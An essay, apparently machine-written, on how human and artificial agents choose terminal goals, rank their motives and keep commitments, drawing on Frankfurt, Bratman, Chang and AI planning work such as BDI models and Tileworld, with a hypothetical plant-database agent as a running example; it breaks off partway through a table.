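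Schmidtz contrasts people like Kate with *Homo economicus*, the purely self-interested agent of economic models, who maximises profit because the theorist stipulates that he does. He never wonders whether profit is worth having. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) makes a similar objection to AI agents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that agents try to work out what people want instead of optimising fixed objectives, but people can want pointless things. Wright and Sparks would like machines to respond to reasons for adopting ends, though they doubt that machines will ever have the autonomy Kant described.

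### Making a vague end specific

Kate's wish for a career told her very little about what to do. Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson think many ends are like this, and that much of practical reasoning consists in making them more specific. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as one before she can look for a way to have it. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds this idea in Aristotle. He takes Aristotle's remark about "means" to cover the constituents of an end as well. On this reading, a doctor who never asks whether to heal may still ask what health would consist in for a particular patient. Other scholars dispute the reading, but the idea doesn't depend on it.

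It also offers a solution to the puzzle. If the woman goes to see a play, the bus ride is a means to her entertaining evening, but the entertaining evening consists in seeing the play. She can choose the play because she wants an entertaining evening and still enjoy the play for its own sake.

It is hard to say what makes one way of filling in a vague end better than another. Kolnai himself thought the process was "shot through with arbitrariness". Sarah Broadie argued that it cannot be inference, because a definite conclusion does not follow from an indefinite premise. Adding ordinary facts doesn't help. Adding a premise about what the end amounts to would help, but then we have to ask where that premise came from.

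Richardson argues in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, that people should make a vague end specific in the way that fits best with all their other ends. Suppose the plant-database agent has the vague end of adding to knowledge. It could make this specific by recording the language in a dictionary or by measuring leaves. If it also wants to do work that nobody else is likely to do, and other people are already measuring leaves, the dictionary fits better. This is a reason to choose the dictionary, but only for an agent with that other end. Gibbard's Caligula could make his vague end of cruelty specific in the same way, and his ends would still all fit together.

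Schmidtz makes a different objection, that a person can deliberate about whether to run or use an exercise bike without asking whether to exercise. In the same way, the agent might settle on the dictionary without considering whether knowledge is worth adding to. Richardson tries to answer this kind of worry by extending his method to ultimate ends. The most general end then also has to fit with the others, and a person can revise it if it does not. Richardson (1994) defends the resulting theory at book length.

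### Learning from experience what is worth wanting

In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram (1993) replies to Broadie that the missing premise comes from experience. Someone who doesn't know whether a mime troupe is entertaining can find out by going to see it, and Millgram thinks people learn which ends are worth having in much the same way.

His main example is Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. One tree had lost almost all its leaves, and she tried to save it because a new one would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, which thrilled her. She came to want to care for trees, and then to bring living things in general back to health, though she had neither aim when she started. She decided that her next job would involve such work.

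Millgram thinks pleasure is a fallible sign that something is desirable, just as a feeling of conviction is a fallible sign that a belief is true. A man who looks in the refrigerator and sees milk feels sure that it is there, but he did not look in order to feel sure. Millgram therefore rejects the explanation that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and had discovered a new way to get it, because it treats the sign as her goal. Someone who wanted only the feeling of conviction could seek out persuasive salesmen, but they would stop convincing him once he realised what he was doing. Pleasures similarly stop satisfying a person who no longer cares whether they come from anything worthwhile.

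Fehige's account of desire gives the other side a better reply. Roughly, he says that something is dear to a person if picturing it fully would please her. By that test, reviving plants may have been dear to Michelle before she tried it, and she merely discovered this through the tree. Whether she acquired an end or discovered one then depends partly on what an end is. If an end is something a person actually pursues, as Schmidtz defines it, she acquired one.

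Learning by experience also has a practical limit. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig ran an experiment in which people had to learn how much they valued various goods by trying them. The subjects tried fewer new goods over time and came to underestimate what the goods were worth. People tend to discover that they have overrated something because they try it, but they may never try something they underrate. Michelle might always have thought sick trees were a nuisance if she had not come across one through her job.

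### Working towards a value one only partly sees

Michelle came across a value by accident, but people also go looking for values they do not yet properly understand. Someone might take a class to learn to love classical music. She can't yet hear what music lovers hear, so she can't act on their reasons, but she isn't acting on a whim either. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls this aspiration.

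Callard thinks other theories miss it because they accept a dilemma, which she adapts from Galen Strawson's attack on moral responsibility. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already valued. If they don't follow, they came to her by chance or from outside. Either way, she has not created a new self. Kate could be accused of only working out what she already valued, since she already wanted a career when she chose surgery. Callard makes a similar point about a Wall Street banker who quit to go to clown school, as he had wanted to do since he was a teenager. He needed courage, but he had very little to learn about what he wanted.

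Callard's solution is to let the later self set the standard. When a smoker resolves to quit, his earlier self sets a rule for his later self. The music student instead looks up to the person she hopes to become, who will understand music, and tries to act as that person would. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic": one side of them appeals to her as she is now, and only the later person will fully see the other. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because the student's present desires get her to class, while the later self provides the standard for judging her efforts.

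The process is gradual. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason describes how people who become parents first imagine parenthood and spend time watching children. The moment they say "let's go for it" is only one part of a longer change.

The authority of the later self is harder to accept. A cult recruit may also feel that she half understands something, and in ten years she may be grateful that she persisted. If the later self's approval were enough, her time in the cult would count as a success. Callard can avoid this by saying that aspiration is a kind of learning, which requires something valuable to learn about, but then she needs a way to tell real values from apparent ones. The later self may also be unnecessary. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, distinguishes the partial grasp of a value from proleptic reasons. If the student already hears a little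 of what is good in the music, that may be reason enough to go to class.

### The motives an agent starts with

None of these philosophers shows how to choose a terminal goal from nothing. Schmidtz's argument requires a given desire, and he admits that it does not apply to someone who has no wish to live, unless some other desire takes its place. Richardson's account requires a vague end to make specific, and Callard's requires an inkling of the new value. Millgram's requires the least, since Michelle had no earlier end that caring for trees was supposed to serve, but she still had to be capable of enjoying it, and she had a practical reason to start on the tree.

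Frankfurt, in a passage Schmidtz quotes, says that a person cannot even ask how to live unless he already cares about some things. Street's theory has a similar consequence for an agent's first aim. If a choice of ends must be independent of all earlier motives, no human being has ever chosen an end.

Kate's earlier motives also didn't settle which career she would choose. Becoming an astronaut would have satisfied her wish for a career too. If she found nothing to decide between the two, she had a reason to choose surgery but no reason to choose it *over* space flight. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that commitment can create a reason in cases like this, though she then has to answer the bootstrapping objection. Kate can also do without such a reason. She needed to choose something, and surgery met that need, just as the man who couldn't decide between cars still had a reason to buy the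 one he bought.

An earlier motive undermines an agent's claim to have chosen a goal if the motive already contains that goal. If the institute had trained the agent to value preserving dying languages above everything else, the agent would have chosen which language to record, but not the goal of preserving languages. If training gave it only a tendency to look for projects, the agent did much more of the choosing itself.

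## What puts one motive above another?

Once the plant-database agent has taken up the dictionary, it has at least two motives, and someone at the institute may ask which comes first. They might mean whether the agent records the language for the sake of the database, which job it would drop if it had time for only one, or which motive it wants to act on. These questions can have different answers because each is about a different way of ordering motives.

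When motives are ordered by means and end, a terminal goal ranks above the instrumental goals that serve it. When they are ordered by strength or weight, a motive ranks higher if it pulls harder or counts for more. When they are ordered by endorsement, the top motive is the one the agent wants to act on.

Suppose an office worker cares about his work only because it pays the rent, but enjoys chatting with colleagues for its own sake. If we rank his motives by means and end, work comes below paying the rent, but we can't rank work against chatting because neither is a means to the other. If we rank them by strength, chatting comes first on a dull afternoon, when he wants to chat more than he wants to work. Yet he would prefer to be moved by his wish to work. He endorses a weaker, purely instrumental motive over a stronger, terminal one, so an agent's terminal goals are not always the motives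 it endorses.

A motive's strength can also differ from its weight. In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) points out that "what one most wants" may mean what one desires most strongly or what one values most. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet he places no positive value on the injury, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. The mathematics of a utility function doesn't determine whether its numbers measure strength of desire or judgements of worth.

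### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt developed the idea of endorsement in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want one is a second-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act.

Some second-order desires don't concern the will. A doctor who treats addicts may want to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better, while making sure he never takes it. Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to be their will. He calls this kind of second-order desire a second-order volition.

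Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and always give in to the same irresistible craving, and who differ only in what they endorse. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug, but he also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug, he can say that he is acting against his will, even though the craving is in a literal sense his own. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which of them moves him.

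A wanton can be intelligent and may deliberate carefully about how to get the drug. So an artificial agent that skilfully maximised a utility function would still be a wanton if it had no preference about which motives it acted on. Frankfurt counts only beings with second-order volitions as persons, though his ordering of motives doesn't depend on this definition. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the definition a bit stipulative, because an adult without any such volitions would still seem to be a person.

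Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely, because he wants this desire to move him. So a person can endorse a motive that is bad for him.

### Watson's objection

Watson asks why someone couldn't be a wanton about his second-order desires. The unwilling addict has a craving, a desire to abstain, and a second-order desire that the desire to abstain should win. The second-order desire is still only a desire, so it just adds another competing desire to the conflict. If the addict doesn't care whether he acts on it, it represents him no better than the craving does. A third-order or higher desire in its favour would raise the same doubt.

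Watson gives the example of a person whose upbringing has left them with an aversion to divorce, even though they see no justification for staying married. Suppose a woman like this wants to leave her husband but, because of her upbringing, wishes she didn't want to. Her wish is of a higher order than her desire to leave, but the desire to leave is the one that fits her own judgment about the marriage.

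Watson would rather classify motives by where they come from. Hunger, anger and upbringing can all produce desires whatever a person judges to be good, whereas other desires arise from the judgement that something is worth doing. People usually ask first what is worth doing, and only then, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on. On this account, a man who thinks his work is worth doing will want his desire to work to be effective, but his second-order volition is a by-product of that judgement. (Michael Bratman gives a similar role to people's standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons.)

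Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, offers a good partial answer. People recognise many things as valuable and quite reasonably take no interest in them. A cellist may judge that famine relief is worth more than her string quartet and still devote herself to the quartet without inner conflict. Ranking the two by worth doesn't determine which motives she stands behind, so Frankfurt still has to explain what does.

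### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt's 1971 essay already contained a short reply. When a person identifies decisively with a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no question about them remains. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because the person seems merely to have refused to go further.

Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, which Peeters (2016) discusses in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt compares a person examining his desires to someone checking a sum. She could keep adding up the figures, but if her results agree and she expects later checks to agree too, she has a reason to stop. Likewise, someone who finds no conflict or doubt in what he wants can decide to stop examining it, and that decision makes the desire fully his own.

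This is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but the analogy is weaker than it looks. Repeating a sum is useful because there is a correct total. Frankfurt doesn't believe that anything is important independently of what people care about, so a person's lack of conflict shows only that his motives are consistent with one another.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt relied on satisfaction instead. A person is satisfied with a desire when he has no tendency to alter his condition. This absence doesn't need another desire to support it, so the regress can't start again. But a person may also lack that tendency because he is exhausted or indifferent. Watson had in mind someone who has a second-order desire but doesn't care about it, and such a person might well leave it alone. Frankfurt could require the satisfied person to have examined himself and found nothing he wants to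 change, but then the person's evaluation would give the desire its standing, much as Watson said. Peeters also thinks that both replies stop the regress but create another serious problem, since identification requires an unhealthy degree of self-control and satisfaction requires too little.

David Velleman questioned whether disowning a desire is good for anyone. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father, and repressed the hatred. Velleman thinks the man became ill because he tried to cut himself off from his hatred, and that Frankfurt prescribes the same thing as a cure. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, and that identification does not require this. He seems to be right, at least about the unwilling addict, who knows that he wants the drug.

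### What a person cannot help caring about

In his later lectures, Frankfurt puts more weight on caring than on orders of desire. A man with an idle wish to flick away a crumb may be willing to act on it, but he would not mind if the wish disappeared. If he cared about something, he would want to keep wanting it, and would try to renew the desire if it began to fade.

People cannot help caring about some things, including whatever they love. A mother can't stop loving her child just by deciding to, and she can't bring herself to do certain things to the child even though she is physically able to. Frankfurt calls such limits volitional necessities. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* retells his example of Martin Luther, who declared, "Here I stand; I can do no other," although he knew that in one sense he could do otherwise.

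For Frankfurt, love gives people reasons to act but doesn't itself rest on reasons. This gives him a new way to stop the regress. If the mother asks which of her desires to endorse, she will eventually reach her love for her child. She doesn't need a higher-order desire to support that love, and she can't seriously consider giving it up.

An addict can't help wanting his drug either, so Frankfurt needs to distinguish him from Luther. Frankfurt (2009) says in *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love* that people perform some actions entirely voluntarily, without compulsion, even though they have no real alternative. The difference is presumably that Luther supports the limit on his will, whereas the unwilling addict fights his craving. But then the explanation still depends on endorsement, and the willing addict, who would restore his craving if it faded, looks uncomfortably like Luther.

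Frankfurt does stop the regress, then. The mother's questioning ends at her love, and this stopping point isn't arbitrary, because she couldn't simply have picked another. But he doesn't show that her love has any authority over her beyond the fact that she has no further motive behind it. Watson's position is similar. He says that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of other values they hold, so nobody can step outside all of them at once. He and Frankfurt mainly disagree about whether this standpoint consists of judgements or of things a person cares about.

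### Orders that engineers build

Engineers can order an artificial agent's motives in several ways. A reward signal is a number that a training program gives a learning system after it acts. The program then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely, so the signal affects how strong the system's tendencies become. What goals the system learns is a separate question from how strong those tendencies are. A utility function orders outcomes by weight. In a layered stack of goals, a higher goal limits the lower ones however much weight they carry.

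*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a design for a stack of this kind but does not report a working system. The top layer is a safety constitution that nobody may change. The layers below it are, in order, the agent's founding mission, its owner's goal, a self-improvement objective that the agent draws from experience, and its current task. Lower layers "may narrow but not override higher layers."

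If the plant-database agent had this design, its mission might be to look after botanical records, and the institute's goal might be to keep this database accurate. A task to merge duplicate orchid entries would narrow that goal, but the agent should refuse a task to delete every entry with a troublesome name because it would override the goal.

Within these limits, the agent weighs its options. It multiplies an action's estimated chance of success by its value, then subtracts the risk and the cost. Here are some invented figures:

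- merging the orchid entries: (0.9 × 10) − 1 − 2 = 6
- deleting the troublesome entries: (1 × 12) − 1 − 1 = 10

Deletion scores higher, but the agent merges the entries because the higher layers rule out deletion regardless of its score. If the institute had put everything into a single utility function, a large enough number could have led the agent to delete them.

The stack would probably not allow the dictionary either. When the owner sets no new goal, Yang lets the agent adopt its own subgoal only if the subgoal stays within the existing goals, adds no permissions, has measurable success criteria and a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. In its idle time, the agent may test itself, replay failed tasks or do other work within its current mission. Recording a language falls outside a botanical mission, so the institute would have to approve it.

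The stack resembles Frankfurt's hierarchy in that higher levels govern lower ones. But Frankfurt's higher level consists of the agent's own attitudes to its desires, whereas in Yang's design the owner and protected software outside the agent keep the levels in order. The agent has a model of itself and checks each task against its goals, which is something like the self-monitoring that Frankfurt starts from. However, it checks whether the task fits a signed goal contract, not whether it wants to act on the mission in that contract. Its objective for improving itself comes closest to a second-order desire because it concerns the agent's own dispositions, but an outside evaluator decides whether a change goes through.

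Yang also deliberately gives the agent no self-preservation objective and puts the shutdown mechanism beyond its control. Frankfurt thinks that people love living, and that self-preservation is a basic motive and perhaps the most commanding of their terminal goals.

Some philosophers would say the design leaves out caring. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?* (2014) gives heat-seeking missiles and chess computers as examples of things that have goals but don't care about them, since caring involves emotions such as fear when what one cares about is threatened. Frankfurt doesn't require such emotions, because he thinks love is essentially a matter of the will and doesn't have to come with any particular feelings. An artificial agent could therefore have his kind of hierarchy without fear or joy. It would need a preference about which of its motives it acted on,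 and to care about a goal, it would also have to want to keep that goal.

The three ways of ordering motives also differ in what can change them.

| Ordering | What sits on top | What can revise it | What conflict looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means and end | Terminal goals | New beliefs about what leads to what, which change only the instrumental goals | Two goals call for incompatible means, such as different uses of the same spare hour |
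| Strength or weight | The strongest desire, or the outcome with the highest number | Appetite, habit or training; for an engineered utility function, anyone able to rewrite the numbers | A tug of war or a trade-off, in which the agent goes with the stronger or heavier side |
| Endorsement | The motive the agent wants to act on, and ultimately what it cannot help caring about | Reflection, though the agent cannot simply decide to care about something else | The agent acts against its own will, like the unwilling addict, or cannot settle which motive to stand behind |

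## How does a commitment differ from a terminal goal?

An agent's terminal goal determines what would count as success, but it can leave open what the agent should do next. A commitment settles which questions the agent will treat as closed while it pursues that goal. Suppose the plant-database agent values a full record of the dying language for its own sake. By that standard, a dictionary with verbs is better than one without, but the standard doesn't determine whether to record verbs or kinship terms next. The agent settles this by deciding to record verbs on Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes it does so without reconsidering the options.

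An agent can have a terminal goal without a commitment, or a commitment without a terminal goal. A man may want his estranged brother's friendship for its own sake all his life and never commit to doing anything about it. A student may commit to an accountancy course that she values only for the salary it will lead to.

Most commitments serve a terminal goal, as the Tuesday sessions do. Others make a vague goal specific, as when an agent that wants to add to knowledge commits to compiling a dictionary. Sartre's student needed a commitment to choose between two things he already valued, his mother and the fight against the occupiers. A commitment can also become a terminal goal, as surgery did for Kate, or as keeping its word might for an agent that wants others to trust it. Even then, the goal and the commitment have different functions. Kate operates because she values surgery, while her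 commitment means she doesn't have to ask every morning whether she should have been an astronaut.

### Why plans resist reconsideration

Someone with unlimited time to think would need commitments much less, because she could work out and do the best thing at every moment. The philosopher Michael Bratman bases his theory of planning on the fact that nobody has unlimited time. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding only when the time comes. They often have too little time to deliberate when they need to act. They also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities, so they have to be able to count on what they will do.

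His example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan is partial because he has not yet decided how to get to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine because he has already arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon. He then weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab and a bus. He still uses his desires and beliefs to choose between options, but his earlier intentions determine which options he considers. For this to work, his plans have to be consistent with one another and with his beliefs, and he has to fill in the missing steps in time.

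Plans would break down if an agent reopened every question whenever something changed. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement based on what the agent knows now, with no general presumption in its favour if the agent's current view turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out the pressure to keep intentions stable. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than expected, though they can still pay. If they reconsidered, they might prefer the concert. But reconsidering takes time, and they may have fitted the rest of their evening around the theatre.

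The benefit of changing his mind may therefore be too small to justify the effort of reconsidering. Bratman calls this a "would-change/not-worth-it" case. He can then reasonably go to the theatre, even though he would reasonably have gone to the concert if he had stopped to think or had started the evening with no plan. He ultimately wants the same thing from the evening either way.

A person with a plan cannot be sure whether reconsidering it is worthwhile without doing some of the reconsidering. Bratman answers that people mostly rely on habits, such as a knack for noticing which problems are serious enough to justify reopening a plan. Such a habit is reasonable if it satisfies the person's rational desires well enough in the long run. A person who keeps to a plan out of a reasonable habit acts reasonably, even when reopening the plan would have turned out better.

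This resembles rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by their consequences and actions by the rules. It therefore invites J. J. C. Smart's objection that it is "rule-worship" to follow a generally useful rule when one can see that breaking it would do better this time. Bratman restricts his argument to avoid this objection, and he rejects the unrestricted version, suggested by Edward McClennen, as an account of reflective human planners. He conjectures, however, that the unrestricted version may suit AI researchers designing an artificial planner with limited resources. This conjecture has some merit, because an engineer has to choose one habit for all the cases the planner will meet, without a particular exception in view.

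### Policies and unity over time

Some plans are about what to count as a reason and how much weight to give it. A woman with a demanding job might adopt a policy of giving her children's requests more weight than her manager's while she is at home. The policy doesn't determine what she does on any particular evening, but it affects her decision in the same way every evening.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, argues that such policies help unify an agent's life. They are part of the standpoint from which the agent decides, and because they last, they connect its standpoint from one day to the next. Its plans also refer to one another, since today's plan continues yesterday's and leaves something to be done tomorrow. These links resemble the psychological continuity that philosophers in the tradition of John Locke use to explain what makes someone the same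 person over time.

Bratman applies this to Sartre's student. Suppose he decides to stay with his mother, then reconsiders and decides to join the Free French. Each choice follows from a value he holds and does not think anything outweighs, so he governs himself both times. But the choices are not coherent over time, and Bratman thinks he governs himself over time less fully than if he had kept to his first decision. The same consideration would have favoured fighting if he had first decided to fight, so it doesn't show that staying was the better choice.

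People can also change their plans for good reasons. A law student who learns of a conclusive reason to switch from criminal law to tort law would be stubborn to refuse, and switching would not end her larger plan to earn a law degree. Keeping to a plan is not always self-governance, either. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens, but while they sang, the ropes were controlling him.

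It is harder to explain why the student's wavering should count against his self-governance. One argument is that the function of plans is to settle matters, so the student interferes with that function by dropping his plan. Bratman admits that this argument is inconclusive, because plans may have that function only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour them, and the student never thought that about either option.

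Bratman therefore adds a comparison with two people who do something together. Each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and each fits the details of their own plan to the other's. Someone who decides in advance how to answer difficult questions at an evening interview, and then answers them that way, stands in a similar relation to her earlier self. The comparison is only partial, since her earlier self can influence her later self but not the other way round. It still shows fairly clearly what the student loses, because he is a bit like a partner who walks off halfway through a job. But the comparison will persuade him to stick to his plan only if he cares about acting as one agent over time.

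### The bootstrapping objection

The idea that a commitment gives the agent a new reason faces the same bootstrapping objection as the decision to walk to Edinburgh. In a starker example from *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang, 2013), a man who has no reason to cut off his thumb at noon doesn't acquire one by intending to do it.

Even if the objection is right, decisions can still matter in two other ways. First, a man who still intends to cut off his thumb, and knows that he needs a knife to do it, is inconsistent if he refuses to pick one up. Philosophers call this a failure of structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. He can resolve the inconsistency by dropping the intention, so it does not show that he has any reason to pick up the knife.

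Second, the effects of a decision can provide ordinary reasons. A woman who decides to go to the shop and drives halfway there has a better reason to go on than she had to set out, because less of the trip remains. Her decision produced this reason indirectly, by leading her to drive.

Bratman accepts the objection, and his theory of stable plans does not need intentions to be basic reasons. In a later essay, *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, he argues that people normally have a reason to keep their intentions consistent and to fit means to ends, because doing so is part of governing themselves. He defends this view against the charge of bootstrapping. The man with the knife could satisfy such a reason by giving up his plan, so that reason need not count in favour of cutting off his thumb.

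On this view, Kate would be unwise to keep reconsidering her choice of career, but her decision has not given her more reason to be a surgeon than to be an astronaut.

### Chang: willing something to be a reason

Ruth Chang thinks this underestimates what people do when they commit themselves. She is interested in "internal" commitments, which a person can make alone, to another person or to a project such as writing a book. A promise is different because somebody has to receive it. In her example, if Harry is a barista you chat to every morning, you have a reason to tip him generously but not to give him a kidney. If you have committed yourself to Harry as a partner, you may have a reason to give him one.

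Chang considers several explanations of what the commitment adds. It can't be a desire to help Harry, because nobody can acquire a desire by deciding to have it. People are also committed to things they don't want to do, such as a middle-aged man's morning exercises. It isn't endorsement of a desire, as in Frankfurt's hierarchy, because endorsement is directed at one's own mind, whereas a commitment to Harry is directed at Harry. Explaining it as an intention to help him faces the bootstrapping objection.

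Bratman's policies about what to treat as a reason come closest, but Chang thinks they face a dilemma. If Harry's need is not already a reason, treating it as one is pretending, which a clear-headed person could not do. If it is already a reason, the policy did not make it one.

Chang's own proposal is that a person who commits herself *wills* something to be a reason, and under the right conditions her willing makes it one. Chang compares this to giving a word a meaning. A teacher who wants a word for papers that are clearly written, interesting and insightful can stipulate that "glig" means this, and the word then has that meaning for her.

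If there were no limits on this power, the man could will himself a decisive reason to cut off his thumb. Chang therefore separates "given" reasons, which a person has whatever she wills, from "voluntarist" reasons, which she creates. The reason not to cause unnecessary suffering is a given one. Voluntarist reasons can arise only when given reasons run out, which happens in two kinds of case:

- The given reasons do not favour either option, and the options are not exactly equal either. A voluntarist reason can then tip the balance.
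- The given reasons favour one option, but it is indeterminate by how much. A voluntarist reason can then narrow the gap but never reverse the result.

Chang illustrates the second case with an oncologist who is close to developing a cancer vaccine. Donating a kidney to Harry would take away the creativity she needs for the breakthrough, so she has most reason to keep the kidney. Committing herself to Harry would give her more reason to donate, but she would still have most reason not to. The same limit applies to the Mafioso in Cohen's objection to Korsgaard. He can add to his reasons for shooting his rival's kneecaps, but he can't make it what he has most reason to do. The man at noon can't make cutting off his thumb the reasonable choice either.

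Kate fits the first case. If a slightly higher salary for astronauts would not have settled the matter for her, that suggests the two careers were not exactly equal. By committing herself to medicine, she gives herself most reason to become a surgeon. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, thinks this helps explain why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street while others have most reason to teach or to scuba dive. She doubts that their psychology and surroundings alone could explain such differences.

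A critic may ask what reason Kate has to will in favour of surgery and not space flight. If she has one, her given reasons had not run out. Chang replies that Kate can have a given reason to will rather than toss a coin, because willing puts her in control of her reasons. But reasons don't guide which option she wills in favour of, just as they don't guide which meaning a person stipulates for "glig". This stops the regress, but it also makes the step that creates the new reason a bare choice, much as Sartre thought.

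The comparison with words is also open to doubt. A person can stipulate what a word means for her because meaning depends on how people use words, but a realist about value will say that reasons don't depend on people in this way. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang argues that social practices, principles, interests and values do not adequately explain the power. She concludes that it needs another kind of explanation, but a sceptic could just as easily conclude that nobody has it.

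These commitments also seem too easy to leave, because what a person wills she can stop willing. Chang accepts this, and says that people sometimes call it falling out of love. She points out that leaving usually has consequences anyway, such as alimony, because the other person has come to rely on the commitment. That is true, but it means that much of what holds people to their commitments is the ordinary reason not to let others down. Suppose Kate switched to space flight the day after choosing medicine, before anyone relied on her choice. If she had really withdrawn her will, Chang could not say that she was going against a voluntarist reason. Chang's theory is therefore better at explaining how a commitment could add a reason than at explaining why it should last, and the reverse is true of Bratman's.

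### Persistent goals

AI researchers mainly took up Bratman's side of the subject, because a programmer can write a rule for when a program should stop pursuing something. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), describe how an agent is committed to a goal by stating the conditions under which it can drop it. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it wants *p* to become true later, believes that *p* is not true now, and will not give up the goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. In symbols, leaving out the agent's name:

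P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and □ means "always". BEFORE(A, B) means that if B ever happens, A happens first. If *p* is "the dictionary is complete", the agent can stop wanting to complete it only after it believes that it has finished or that it never can. Cohen and Levesque also allow a weaker, relativised commitment, which an agent may also drop under some further condition, such as believing that the institute has withdrawn its permission.

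The definition applies to both terminal and instrumental goals, so a program could hold on to the goal of buying printer paper in this way. Dropping a goal under such a rule differs from goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from a goal without deciding to give it up.

Cohen and Levesque define intentions in terms of beliefs and goals. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) instead treat intention as a separate attitude on a par with the other two. Their belief-desire-intention (BDI) model represents the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. The agent's beliefs determine which trees it thinks possible, its goals determine which branches it would like to follow, and its intentions determine which branches it has settled on. An agent can believe that a filling always hurts, and intend to have a tooth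 filled, without intending the pain.

Rao and Georgeff then define three kinds of commitment. Below, φ is what the agent intends to bring about, ◊ means "eventually" and U means "until". "Inevitable" means on every branch, and "optional" means on at least one. I is short for INTEND(inevitable ◊φ), the intention that φ will eventually come about whatever happens.

- Blind: I → inevitable (I U BEL(φ))
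- Single-minded: I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◊φ)))
- Open-minded: I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◊φ)))

Suppose the plant-database agent intends to record all eleven speakers, but one dies before the agent reaches her. A blindly committed agent keeps the intention until it believes it has recorded all eleven. A single-minded agent drops the intention once it no longer believes recording them all is possible. An open-minded agent also drops it then, because in this model an agent can't have a goal it believes is unachievable. But the open-minded agent would also have dropped the intention while all eleven were alive if recording them were no longer one of its goals.

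Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. The result is weaker than it sounds because they assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and blind commitment allows only one way of losing it. The agent whose speaker has died would therefore have to end up with a false belief. Rao and Georgeff point out that the proof doesn't use their axiom linking intentions to actions, so the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They prove a more useful theorem about single-minded agents that carry out only intentional actions and keep the relevant beliefs as they go. They are also particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means.

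None of these rules accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. A single-minded agent would stick to its plan as long as success was possible, even if a much better plan turned up that would take only a minute to consider.

### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers studied this in a simulated world called Tileworld. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes a simulated robot and an unpredictably changing environment, both of which an experimenter can adjust. In the original game, the robot scored points by pushing tiles across a grid into holes. The hypothesis was that the best way for an agent to manage its own reasoning depends largely on its environment.

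Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested an agent in a simplified world where it scored by reaching holes before they disappeared. They varied how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering, and how quickly the world changed relative to the agent's speed. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured the agent's score against the total available. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time checking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a new one had appeared.

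In an invented example of this trade-off, the plant-database agent draws up a four-week timetable of calls with the speakers. Each weekend, a family's arrangements may change and make the timetable stale. A stale timetable wastes six hours a week until the agent reviews it. A Monday morning review takes two hours and corrects it.

If the chance of a change is 15% each weekend, the chance that an unreviewed timetable is stale by week *k* is 1 − 0.85ᵏ. Over the four weeks, the chances are 0.15, 0.28, 0.39 and 0.48, which add up to about 1.29 stale weeks, so an agent that never reviews can expect to lose about 7.7 hours. An agent that reviews every Monday loses no time to a stale timetable but spends eight hours on reviews. If it reviews only on the third Monday, it spends two hours on the review and can expect to lose about 3.5 more to a stale timetable. The table gives the expected loss in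 hours for this rate of change and two others.

| Chance of change each weekend | Never reviews | Reviews on the third Monday | Reviews every Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
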